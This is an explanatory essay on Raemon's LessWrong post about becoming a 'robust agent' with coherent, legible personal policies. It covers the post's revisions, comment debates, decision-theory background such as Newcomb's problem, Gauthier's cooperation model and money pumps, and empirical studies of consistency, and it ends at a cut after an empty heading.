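# "Being a Robust Agent": Raemon's case for coherent, legible personal policies

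## What the post advises, and to whom

In *Being a Robust Agent* (2018), Raemon argues that some people should deliberately choose the general rules by which they make decisions, so that the rules hold up in unfamiliar situations and other people can understand and trust them. He calls someone who does this a robust agent. As in economics and computer science, an "agent" is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, though in this essay it mostly means a person. A policy is a general rule for how to act in a type of situation, such as keeping friends' secrets, as opposed to a single choice, such as not mentioning one friend's divorce at dinner.

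The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum and group blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009, and his early essays, called the Sequences, set its tone. People who adopted the approach in these essays often call themselves rationalists. Raemon is the username of Raymond Arnold. According to LessWrong, he has been one of its organisers since 2011, belongs to the team that runs the site, and created the Secular Solstice, a winter celebration that groups in many countries now hold. He writes as a participant, and the essay cites no studies. In the comments he said he was not an expert or even an especially competent amateur, and in the essay he describes absorbing the outlook over several years among people who had more of it than he did.

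### Two versions of the text

Raemon published the essay on 18 October 2018. In the winter of 2019–20, LessWrong held its first annual review, in which users nominated posts from 2018, reviewed them and voted on the best. When LessWrong announced the review, it offered authors the chance to edit their posts in response to feedback. Raemon's essay was one of 75 posts that received at least two nominations, according to *The Review Phase*, the site's notice for the middle stage.

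Raemon later rewrote the post heavily. He said the original had gestured vaguely at an idea, and he broke that idea into four named components, while warning that a more specific account might also be more mistaken. He also added a section on why the idea matters, which Zvi Mowshowitz, another LessWrong writer, had found missing in his review. Raemon briefly changed the title to "Being a Robust, Coherent Agent", since he thought coherence best described the sort of agent to become and robustness the reason for wanting to. He changed it back after deciding that the longer name was clunky and hearing privately that it worked less well as a label.

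The current post is the second version, but some older comments quote the first. In the first version, quoted by the site's project lead Oliver Habryka, Raemon told readers not to get upset with people who fail to cooperate when they have too little incentive to do so. The current version is milder. Raemon writes that anger is sometimes enough of an incentive, but that it often fails or rewards the wrong thing. A passage quoted by the user TurnTrout shows that the first version already tied the idea to long-term coordination with others, especially on ambitious projects in new territory.

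### When instinct and common wisdom run out

People are by default "a kludgy bundle of impulses", Raemon writes, but they can reflect on how they decide and work out better policies. He recommends this as a way to become more robust, by which he means better able to succeed at novel challenges in complex domains. Some readers will want to do it because they find coherence aesthetically appealing.

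He concedes a good deal at the outset. Someone with simple, well-understood goals, in a social setting with clear rules, or facing the kind of problem for which human evolution equipped people, may do best by following instinct or folk wisdom. The advice is for other circumstances, and he names five:

- You expect your environment to change, so that the usual strategies stop working.
- You are attempting a complicated plan for which no common wisdom exists, or one that will run into many unusual cases.
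- You need to coordinate with others where no reliable way of doing so exists yet.
- You expect instinct or common wisdom to be wrong in some particular way.
- You are trying to do better than common wisdom, perhaps because your competitors already follow it.

In these situations a person may have to build strategies from scratch. Raemon says the first attempts may turn out worse than what everyone else does, and that the new strategies "might" outperform the inherited ones only in the long term.

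How much this matters depends on what a person wants from life. Raemon thinks the case is nearly obvious for a maximizer, someone who tries to achieve as much of a goal as possible, because hard things are hard enough without contradictory aims and policies that others can exploit. A satisficer, who is content with a good-enough life, has less reason to bother. Raemon still recommends that satisficers consider it, because he thinks cultural clashes and new technology are changing the world too fast for common wisdom to keep up. He claims that almost any reader's environment is unpredictable enough to make a coherent approach worthwhile.

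That last claim goes well beyond the five circumstances and is the essay's least supported step. Some parts of life stay much the same while others change rapidly, and ordinary advice about sleep or friendship is not obviously out of date. Change is also a problem for people who design their own policies, since they cannot foresee the future either. Supporting the claim would require comparing designed and inherited policies under changing conditions, which Raemon does not do.

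### The four components

Raemon presents his breakdown as illustrative and leaves room for other elements.

Raemon begins with *deliberate agency*, which means consciously choosing goals and ways of deciding that survive reflection, instead of going along with whatever mix of habits evolution and social surroundings have produced. While preparing the rewrite, he called this the core of the matter and said that nobody would care about robustness in an environment that was never going to change. He also told a commenter that deliberate agency is a wider category than robust agency. Someone who decides, after careful thought, always to copy the neighbours and not think too hard about it has chosen deliberately but is not a robust agent in Raemon's sense.

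Reflection of this sort requires *gears-level understanding* of oneself, LessWrong's term for knowing how the parts of a thing produce its behaviour, rather than only what it usually does. For example, a man might notice that he snaps at colleagues around four o'clock. If he also knows that this happens because he skips lunch on days with morning meetings, he can change it. Raemon includes skills such as introspection and the ability to alter how one makes decisions. He says the understanding should also cover other people and how one's decisions affect them, and he recommends scientific and mathematical literacy as a way of checking it.

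*Coherence and consistency* concern preferences and plans that contradict each other, at one time or over time. Raemon gives the example of a person who wants to lose weight and also to eat a lot of ice cream. Both desires are legitimate, but it may be impossible to satisfy them together. The person can decide that losing weight matters less than it seemed, or keep eating their favourite foods and cut calories overall. Raemon considers either resolution acceptable, but recommends making the choice knowingly.

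His larger example is a person who wants to make long-term plans that require commitment but also wants the freedom to drop them at any moment. This may annoy the other people in those plans. The choice between commitment and freedom also determines which opportunities will be open later, because each makes further strategies possible, and some of those strategies exclude one another.

According to Raemon, the main benefit of preferences that do not conflict is that they make it easier to strike bargains with other people and with one's future self, such as working late today in exchange for a free day tomorrow. In the comments he added a more immediate problem with conflicting goals, which is that they divide attention, cause stress and waste effort. He writes that preferences may change over time, provided they do so predictably.

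The remaining component, *game-theoretic soundness*, concerns other agents, who have strategies of their own. Some share your interests, some are indifferent to them, and some are actively harming you. They differ in what they believe, whose welfare they care about, how much they have thought about their goals, and how far they follow a considered strategy instead of local incentives. For Raemon, a robust policy must work with confused allies and outright adversaries as well as with well-informed friends, and he includes credible punishments that would leave an adversary worse off for starting trouble.

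Several of Raemon's examples are about judging when cooperation is worthwhile. A robust agent cooperates when that is appropriate, refuses when it is not, and can recognise that a cooperative act will sometimes look like a betrayal. Raemon also suggests asking what would happen if everyone who thinks as you do adopted the same strategy. He wants an actual estimate of how many such people there are and how much effort the strategy would take. Whether it is worth recycling or cleaning up in a shared house depends on the answer, and he warns against pretending that the answer always favours cooperating. Where the incentives to cooperate are too weak, somebody may need to build a new arrangement that strengthens them, but people can attend to only so many such projects.

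### Legibility

Raemon's advice differs from ordinary advice about self-knowledge mainly in its emphasis on legibility, which is how easily other people can see and check the policies someone follows. He ties legibility to self-understanding. A person who has a working model of their own decisions can use it to improve them, and can also show it to others. If the decision procedure makes sense, others can verify it, which gives them a reason for trust that does not depend on liking the person or having known them for years. The group can then take on projects that would otherwise be too risky to start.

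Raemon's most exotic example is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor called Omega rewards people it expects to take only one of two boxes. He advises being the sort of person whose choice even a 90% accurate Omega could clearly foresee. The everyday version is to make it plain to acquaintances that they can trust you with sensitive information or power. He adds the instruction "Deserve Trust", so you must actually follow the policy that others see. He also imagines AI engineers sketching a person's decision-making on a whiteboard and finding it so reliably good that they would build it as software and run it.

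Legibility also limits how clever a policy can usefully be. Raemon reminds readers that they and everyone around them have finite time and computing power. A finely graded scheme of rewards and punishments does no good if other people cannot work it out and see only random noise. This is in tension with the demand for strategies suited to many different kinds of people, since the more cases a policy distinguishes, the harder it is for others to understand. Raemon does not address the difficulty that enemies can read a legible policy too. That helps when the policy is a threat of retaliation, which deters only people who know about it, but it may hurt when the policy reveals which favours a person will never refuse.

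### Reasons to wait, and the reason for writing

One of Raemon's two reasons for not making any of this a priority is that other things may come first. He advises getting a job, enough money and social support before experimenting, as he did himself, because rebuilding one's decision-making can leave a person worse off for a while. LessWrong users call this period the "valley of bad rationality", in which people who have learned some of the techniques, but not yet enough, do worse than before. Raemon describes it as a short-term risk. A later LessWrong post, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, is more pessimistic and suggests that deliberately studying how to succeed may not be worth the effort even over a whole lifetime.

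His other reason is that examining and changing oneself is hard. It takes some intellectual ability, enough social resilience to try unusual strategies, openness to experience, and something like stability or common sense. He says he has seen people hurt themselves trying to rebuild their decision theory from scratch. Even so, he thinks anyone who reads the essay would probably benefit from the attempt someday, once they have some security. He does not explain why LessWrong readers would have stability or a financial cushion.

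Raemon says he wrote the essay less to help individuals than to improve coordination among three overlapping communities: rationalists, effective altruists (who try to do the most good they can) and people working to prevent human extinction. Their members have ambitious goals and many common interests, but they disagree about facts and strategy. He kept seeing what looked to him like strategic mistakes, in which people assumed that everybody else approached coordination problems the same way they did. Then he noticed that he had made such an assumption himself, by taking it for granted that everyone was at least roughly trying to be a robust agent, which "wasn't obviously true in the first place".

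Raemon wanted a name for the idea so that he could bring it up early in a conversation and find out whether the other person shared it. If they both do, they can model each other more easily and negotiate about strategy from common ground; otherwise, it is useful to know that before they rely on each other. The essay can serve this purpose without persuading anyone, which makes it much easier to achieve than the aim of the personal advice.

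### Winning, law thinking and instrumental rationality

A commenter named Shmi read the first version as an elaboration of Yudkowsky's maxim that rationality is systematized winning. Raemon replied that the ideas were related but different. Systematized winning, as he understood it, means finding and doing whatever best serves your goals or, if you don't maximise, whatever gives a good spread of satisfactory outcomes. The maxim does not specify a method for doing this.

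Law thinking means understanding, in theory, what the optimal action would be under given constraints. A civilisation needs people who can do this, but Raemon guessed that most individuals are better off letting someone else work out the optimum, find a decent approximation and simplify it into something easy to learn. Being a robust agent, by contrast, means adopting particular strategies oneself, such as rigorous policies, consistent preferences (or at least a consistent way of settling conflicts between them), and reliable grounds for trusting oneself and others. He summed this up as embodying lawful thinking in order to reach one's goals, but was not sure the summary made sense.

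In the same reply he said he expected the benefit to go to people who find it easy and natural to think in policies, people who dislike solutions that break down in unusual cases, and people whose goals will lead them into such cases and who therefore gain from preparing. He pointed to an earlier LessWrong post on "meta-honesty", which means being honest about when one would lie. He thought the average person would get little from it, but that people who must often conceal information and still need to trust one another might depend on a tool of that kind.

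TurnTrout questioned the distinction between robust agency and instrumental rationality, meaning acting in the way that best achieves one's goals. TurnTrout had read the first version as recommending robust agency to some people even when it was not instrumentally rational for them, which would be strange advice. Raemon answered that he meant becoming a robust agent may be instrumentally rational for some people in some situations and unhelpful for others. He thought the confusion came from two uses of "instrumental rationality". It can mean doing whatever is best by your own values, or using probability theory, game theory and cognitive science to improve your decisions. In the second sense, a person with no gift for those subjects could be "instrumentally rational" and do worse as a result.

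TurnTrout saw no reason to define the term by its tools, and gave rational belief as a parallel. Bayesian probability was for a long time the best available account of how to form beliefs. Logical induction later provided a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Anyone who had defined rational belief as obeying probability theory would have built a gap in that theory into the definition. Raemon said he had never meant slavish use of today's tools, and asked whether going with your gut without reflection is instrumentally rational if your gut happens to be trustworthy. TurnTrout said it is, provided the choice was good in expectation given what you knew, so winning the lottery does not by itself make buying the ticket rational.

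Raemon replied that it is hard to tell which choices are good in expectation without either long experience or a clear theory. He then restated his aim as policies with "knowably good outcomes". He would accept being somewhat less effective in the present to reach longer-term goals reliably.

TurnTrout has the stronger case on the definition, and Raemon said he did not feel strongly about which one to use. If instrumental rationality means whatever serves your goals best, robust agency can only be one candidate method, to be judged by its results. Raemon is still right that the two are not identical, just as a training programme is not the same as being fit. The word "knowably" points to a more interesting difference. Good instincts may serve a person well for decades, but nobody, including that person, can tell beforehand where they will fail. When a policy has reasons that people can inspect,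 they can at least guess where it will fail. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* similarly argues that even if the rational move is the one that wins, practising rationality did not necessarily help anyone find it.

### The Robust Agents tag

The term later became a LessWrong tag for grouping posts by topic. LessWrong defines robust agents as decision-makers who can perform well in many situations, and contrasts them with humans who rely on folk wisdom or instinct and AI systems that pursue only narrow goals. A robust agent's values and ways of deciding fit together, which lets it adapt to a new environment or a competitor's new strategy. *Robust Agents* reached this wording over six edits. Arnold (Raemon) wrote the first draft, and Ruben Bloom, a colleague on the site's team, made small changes. The final text replaced the draft's claim that robust agents can outperform competitors with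 the weaker claim that they can respond to what competitors do.

LessWrong's *Robust Agents* tag covers two quite different subjects. It is on Raemon's essay about personal conduct, and its history page shows that a user applied it to "Robustness to Scale", a post about whether designs for safe AI keep working when a system becomes much more or much less capable than its designers expected.

An unsigned commenter on that history page objects that the definition is "basically just what 'agency' is". This is a fair objection to the tag's definition. LessWrong writers already use "agency" to mean acting effectively on one's surroundings to reach one's goals, and an agent that failed whenever conditions changed would not have much of it. The objection applies less to Raemon's essay, which also asks for self-understanding and for policies that other people can check. A cunning, secretive person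 may have plenty of agency without being legible. The commenter also disputes the remark about narrow goals, and doesn't think they disqualify a system from being an agent or a robust one. That seems right as well, since the number of goals a system has is separate from the number of environments it can cope with, and a chess program whose only goal is to win can still beat every style of play.

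## The theoretical case for predictable and consistent policies

Raemon tells readers to be predictable, easy to read and consistent, but he does little to prove that they should. Philosophers and decision theorists have argued each point much more fully, using calculations, a model of trust and theorems, none of which appear in his essay.

### Taking one box

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and you may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take only that box. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor is right 99% of the time. Omega, the predictor in Raemon's advice, is right only 90% of the time.

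With a 90% accurate predictor, a one-boxer finds the million nine times in ten and averages $900,000. A two-boxer finds it one time in ten and always collects the $1,000, for an average of $101,000. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, one-boxing averages *a* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing averages (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing therefore earns more on average whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than a coin toss.

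This arithmetic assumes that Omega is equally good at recognising both sorts of people. Suppose that 90% of people take one box and Omega predicts one-boxing every time. Omega will be right 90% of the time, but every two-boxer will leave with $1,001,000. One-boxing pays more on average only if one-boxers are more likely than two-boxers to find the million, by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Omega therefore has to be able to tell one-boxers from two-boxers, which is why Raemon advises being recognisable as well as choosing correctly.

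Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, which here is taking both boxes. The predictor has already made her forecast, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. A causal decision theorist can accept the averages above and still take both boxes, because those averages compare people about whom the predictor made different forecasts, and nothing you do now can change her forecast about you. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, defends two-boxing even when both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. It grants that nearly all the one-boxers in this version end up rich and most of the two-boxers do not, but still counts the one-boxers as irrational.

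Yudkowsky and Soares answer with functional decision theory, in which you treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. A predictor who models your reasoning well is in effect doing the same calculation as you, so it makes no sense to imagine yourself taking both boxes while her forecast stays the same.

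Functional decision theory does not treat every correlation this way. In one imaginary case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the theory, you should smoke if you enjoy it, because the lesion contains no model of your reasoning and giving up cigarettes would not remove it. The same distinction applies when an acquaintance predicts your behavior. A friend who works out how you will weigh a decision resembles Omega, but someone who judges you by your accent is closer to the lesion, and the theory gives you no special reason to act as that person expects.

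Yudkowsky and Soares admit a gap in their theory. It requires an agent to consider what would happen if a function gave an output that it logically cannot give, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do that. They also reject the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The predictor responds only to which boxes you will take, not how you decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. The theory has since appeared in a leading philosophy journal, in Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but it remains disputed.

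Much of the essay's advice holds whichever side is right. Suppose someone offers a causal decision theorist a binding commitment to take one box *before* the predictor makes a forecast. She should accept, because the commitment would make the million more likely. With a 90% accurate predictor, it would be worth up to $799,000 to her. The two theories differ on what to do once the boxes are on the table and nothing binds you, but advice about what sort of person to be usually applies before that point.

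The case for consistent policies holds only in part, because under causal decision theory, committing to take one box makes sense only if the commitment is binding and made before Omega studies you. Someone who merely intends to take one box will have a reason to change her mind when she sees the boxes, and a good predictor will foresee this. If Omega studied you last year, a causal decision theorist sees no point in committing today.

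Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is closer to ordinary life. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value your life at $1,000,000. On average, someone who would pay loses about $11,000, mostly because the driver might misjudge them, while someone who would not pay loses about $990,000. Many promises also require the other person to help first and rely on what you will do later. But most drivers can tell their friends about you. If cheating would hurt your reputation enough, causal decision theory already recommends paying, so the lesson from Newcomb's problem adds something only where cheating would have no later consequences.

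Raemon said in the comments that whether to prepare for Omega depends a lot on whether you expect Omega to be simulating you, though he knew some people who were arranging their lives with that sort of concern in mind.

### Being recognised

People can't read one another as well as Omega can, and a person who misjudges a stranger may get hurt. The philosopher David Gauthier modeled this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to show that keeping agreements can be rational even for people who pursue only their own interests. Raemon does not mention Gauthier, but the model gives a more exact account of when legibility is beneficial than the essay does.

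In the model, people meet in pairs, once, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3. If both defect, each gets 1/3. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Some people always defect. The others are conditional cooperators, who cooperate with those they recognise as cooperators and with nobody else. The result depends on three numbers:

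- *r* is the share of conditional cooperators in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a conditional cooperator who meets a defector takes him for a cooperator, while he sees what she is and exploits her.

Everyone gets 1/3 from a meeting in which nobody cooperates. A conditional cooperator gains another 1/3 when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability *rp*. She loses 1/3 when a defector exploits her, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A defector gains an extra 2/3 when he exploits a conditional cooperator, with probability *rq*. Their average payoffs are therefore:

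- conditional cooperator: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- defector: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

Conditional cooperation pays better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, or in other words when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives the condition

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

If half the population cooperates conditionally, *p* must be more than three times *q*. If only a tenth does, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*. Even if nearly everyone does, *p* must be more than twice *q*, because almost everyone a lone defector met would be a potential victim.

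In the model, people who are honest but hard to read do badly. Suppose that *r* is one half, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1. The average conditional cooperator then gets about 0.417 and a defector about 0.367. A woman with the same principles might be so guarded that other cooperators recognise her only one time in ten. Her gains and losses would cancel out, leaving her with 0.333, the same as if nobody ever cooperated. By these payoffs she would do better to defect, though she may value honesty for its own sake. The model also leaves out repeated dealings, in which a reserved person can build up a record that makes up for being hard to read.

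Becoming easier to read raises *p*, but it may also raise *q*, because a defector has to recognise a cooperator before exploiting her. Skill at spotting defectors is what reliably lowers *q*. Anyone who follows Raemon's advice to expose their policies therefore also needs the understanding of other people that he recommends, or they may become a more obvious target.

An agent may be tempted to look like a conditional cooperator and then defect. Gauthier answers that people's dispositions are at least partly visible to others, a property he called translucency. Raemon's advice to deserve trust as well as win it is sound on self-interested grounds only if something like this is true. Where faking is easy, honesty needs a defence other than self-interest.

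Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's argument and then contends that it fails to show that constrained maximisation, Gauthier's name for conditional cooperation, is a rational strategic choice. He thinks the argument may apply only to a single person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can treat *r* as given, because it depends on what the others decide. When *p* is exactly three times *q*, for example, conditional cooperation is the better choice if more than half the others adopt it and the worse choice if fewer do, so rational people might settle on either disposition.

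This is a serious objection to Gauthier, who hoped to derive morality from rational choice, but it matters less for Raemon's personal advice. Someone joining a workplace or circle of friends with settled habits is in roughly the position Franssen describes, and can ask how many people there cooperate and how well they judge newcomers. The objection matters more for Raemon's larger hope of better coordination among whole communities, because there he wants to change the group's habits.

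### Exploitable preferences

Raemon warns against "incoherent exploitable policies" without explaining what makes them exploitable, but decision theorists have a standard example, the money pump. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to get pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less, and someone could repeat these trades until he runs out of pennies.

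Each trade made sense by his own standards. His circular preferences caused the loss, and any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have prevented it. Yudkowsky extends the idea to cases without a swindler. A hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible must spend money at a roughly consistent price per life. If he pays for an expensive way of saving lives after turning down a cheaper one, he could have saved more people with the same money.

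Yudkowsky concludes from examples like these that people who never choose a plan that is worse by their own standards than another available to them will behave *as if* they were maximising expected utility. To maximise expected utility, they would give every outcome a number for how much they want it, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky adds that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. Coherence also doesn't determine what anyone should want, since a person may consistently prefer any of the pizzas.

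The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the general claim in *There are no coherence theorems*, which is mainly about whether advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. Thornley reviews the theorems usually cited for the claim and finds that none of them proves it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences obey four axioms, but it is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are about exploitation, but they concern degrees of belief rather than preferences.

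Thornley mainly challenges the axiom of completeness, which says that for any two options you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. Many people's preferences do not seem to work like this. Suppose you must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that are hard to compare in this way as one of four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

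Gaps also seem to leave you open to a money pump, since you might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But Thornley points out that your preferences never force you to make the second swap. You can follow a rule of never choosing anything you consider strictly worse than an option you have already turned down. This rule protects you without ever requiring you to act against a preference, provided you know which trades are coming, can think ahead, and have no cycles in your strict preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they cannot persuade someone who has gaps.

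In the discussion under Thornley's post, one critic offered a short proof that an agent who sets a price on every switch between states of the world, and cannot be money-pumped, has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but said it ruled out circular preferences without establishing expected-utility maximisation. The critic then agreed that there were no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but called the definition odd, since English summaries of theorems commonly leave out some assumptions. By the end, they agreed on most of the mathematics and were arguing about whether earlier writers had made an error or only written loosely. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, later tried to clear up the confusion with another small theorem, for a setting in which each action fully determines what happens next.

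Thornley is right that avoiding exploitation does not require a complete ranking of everything you might want. This does little to weaken Raemon's advice, because he never asks for one. He asks people to notice contradictions and settle them deliberately, and Thornley's rule is a policy of the kind he recommends, since it governs a whole series of choices. Money pumps give weaker support to some of Raemon's examples. Wanting both to lose weight and to eat ice cream is a conflict between two goals, not a circular preference, and nobody can drain a person's savings merely because she has both desires. She is more likely to waste effort, for example by paying for a diet plan and abandoning it every month.

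### Whether minds work this way

Matt Goldenberg, commenting on the second version of Raemon's essay, doubted whether such an ideal suits humans. He said he liked the idea of being a robust agent in theory but did not endorse it as a goal, because he tended not to believe that a fairly simple and general theory describes how minds reason or ought to reason. Richard Ngo's post "Realism about rationality" is about that belief, and Goldenberg suggested that Raemon link to it and list it as a possible crux, meaning a disagreement on which the conclusion depends.

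Raemon replied that his advice did not depend on it. Some people want to become fully coherent agents who can be described with clean mathematics, but he thought that understanding oneself, being coherent and dealing well with others were each useful anyway. People could generally make their lives better through small improvements in any of them.

Goldenberg thought this answer already assumed a degree of realism. To improve his own life, he often had to get worse at one of these qualities, because his brain did not naturally follow such principles and its efficient habits sometimes directly opposed "naive rationality". Similarly, a good cook who seasons by taste could become more consistent by following written rules, but her soup could get worse.

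Raemon answered that a little more legibility and coherence could save wasted motion even if agency was not mathematically simple. He had come to see realism about rationality as "more like an aesthetic input, than a crux". He had expected the question to matter more for AI safety, because people will scale up AI systems much further than their own minds, so being able to inspect those systems is more important. He also said that some of the people most invested in coherent agency had cosmic-scale goals, including capturing value in other universes and being the sort of person whom others could safely upload to a computer.

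Raemon is right that a rule can be useful without a complete theory of the mind behind it, but this does not fully answer Goldenberg's second point, that partial steps towards coherence can do harm. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives some reason for caution, though it is mostly about artificial agents. Standard theories of rational action treat the agent as a single unit standing outside its environment. Real agents are part of the world they act on, are too small to hold a full model of it, and consist of parts that can work against each other. The paper describes a simple program that can choose between $5 and $10 and looks for proofs about its own behaviour. Given enough time, it takes the $5, because it proves that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. That statement is true only because the program never takes the $10. Such problems mean that the ideal of coherence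 is still unfinished for agents who reason about themselves. They do not show that coherence is bad for people, and it would take evidence to find out whether inconsistent people do worse.

Another commenter, edoarad, found the breakdown into components helpful but asked what coherence was for. The commenter took coherence to mean not contradicting oneself, and consistency to mean being able to commit to future actions. The essay's only argument for coherence seemed to edoarad to be that it helps people trade with their future selves. The commenter cared more about clearing up confusion, not compartmentalizing beliefs, and making clever choices quickly with limited reasoning power. Consistency was, in edoarad's view, mainly a bargain among the different parts of a person in the present, with some parts getting more votes than others.

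edoarad also suspected that Raemon's real motive was to help rationalists understand one another, which would place the benefit under dealings with other people. What edoarad took from the essay was that a person becomes trustworthy, to themselves as well as to others, when it is possible to judge their reasoning adequate.

Raemon said he had not tried to make an airtight or exhaustive case, and had chosen the reasons he was most confident in and could explain quickly. He pointed to the stress and divided attention that conflicting goals cause, and offered a first guess that contradictions do more harm in the moment and inconsistency does more harm over time. He did not address edoarad's remark that there are other ways to become consistent, such as being accountable to somebody, removing distractions and setting up external constraints. The remark matters for his advice because a standing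 appointment with a running partner can get someone out of bed even if she never resolves her conflicting feelings about exercise.

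## Experiments and field data on consistency, planning and trust

No study has tested Raemon's advice as a whole, for example by training one group of people to be robust agents and comparing them with a similar, untrained group some years later. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of it separately, such as choosing consistently, committing to one's behaviour in advance and letting other people see how one decides. None of them mentions Raemon, and many of their experiments involve strangers making small decisions.

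### Consistency and wealth

The best evidence that consistent people do better comes from a large experiment with Dutch households. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) compared people's wealth with the consistency of their choices. A blog post from when the study first circulated, *Who is rational?* (2011), gives the sample as 1,182 households.

As Choi and colleagues explain in an appendix, each participant played 25 rounds, dividing tokens between a blue account and a red one. One account, chosen at random, paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts also varied at random, so a red token might trade for two blue ones in one round and half a blue one in another.

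No single split is wrong, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. Contradictions show up only between rounds. Suppose a woman can have 100 blue tokens, 50 red ones or a mixture at that rate, and she takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round she can have 50 blue or 100 red, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In each round, she could have taken the split she chose in the other round and had a fifth of her budget left over. If she prefers more tokens to fewer, no ranking of the splits makes both choices the best available. A standard measure of consistency is the fraction of each budget that would remain if all the budgets were shrunk just enough to remove such contradictions. This woman scores 0.8, and a score of 1 means no contradictions.

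After allowing for current income, education and family structure, Choi and colleagues found that a participant who was one standard deviation more consistent than another had 15–19% more household wealth. The figure changed little when they also allowed for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test.

That difference is sizeable, but it is a correlation. Someone who is careful with numbers may do well at the token task and also compare mortgage rates, in which case training her to divide tokens consistently would not make her richer. The task also leaves out much of what Raemon means by coherence, since a person could score 1 and still want both long-term commitments and the freedom to drop them.

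### The search for people harmed by inconsistency

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), looked for direct evidence that incoherence harms people and found very little. Their search for studies of money pumps turned up 107 articles, none of which reported anyone repeatedly exploiting a real person through circular preferences.

They also looked at preference reversals, which are easier to produce in a laboratory. A person offered two lottery tickets of about equal value may choose the one with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize, say $5 for the big-prize ticket and $3 for the other. A trader could sell her the big-prize ticket for $5, swap it for the one she prefers, and buy that one from her for $3. She would then have no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

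Of 1,036 articles on such reversals and the rule they break, only four tested whether people lost money because of the reversals. Participants lost money, but in most of these experiments they soon stopped reversing. In one, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading. In another, 52 of 54 participants had stopped after three rounds.

Arkes and colleagues then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. They warn that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that incoherence is harmless, since researchers may have considered the harm too obvious to measure.

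In a few studies, consistent people did no better than others, or did worse. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 800 people in which those whose preferences were inconsistent over time earned more than those whose preferences were consistent. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) measured beliefs about prostate cancer screening among 125 academics, almost all of them economists. The consistency of a person's probability estimates with one another had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

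These results are compatible with the Dutch ones. If being careful with numbers makes people both consistent and rich, consistency will correlate with wealth even though inconsistency itself does little damage.

Another possibility is that inconsistency does more harm when people are slower to notice its effects. Participants in the trading experiments lost money within minutes and could see why, but someone who keeps savings at 1% while paying 20% on a credit card may not notice the loss for years. This explanation would support Raemon's case, since he is mainly concerned with long plans and unfamiliar situations, but neither study tests it.

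Arkes and colleagues also argue that sensible behaviour can look inconsistent. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. His preference between an apple and nothing seems to depend on a second apple that he does not take, which breaks a standard axiom of rational choice, but he is following a rule against taking the last one. The example does little to weaken Raemon's case for consistent *policies*, because anyone who knows the guest's rule can predict what he will do.

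Their argument from limited time is more troublesome. A person who holds 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs to check for contradictions. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days. The article's figure of more than six years appears to be a slip. Nobody can become coherent by checking every pair of beliefs, so people can follow Raemon's advice only if it means resolving the contradictions that cause trouble.

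### Deciding in advance

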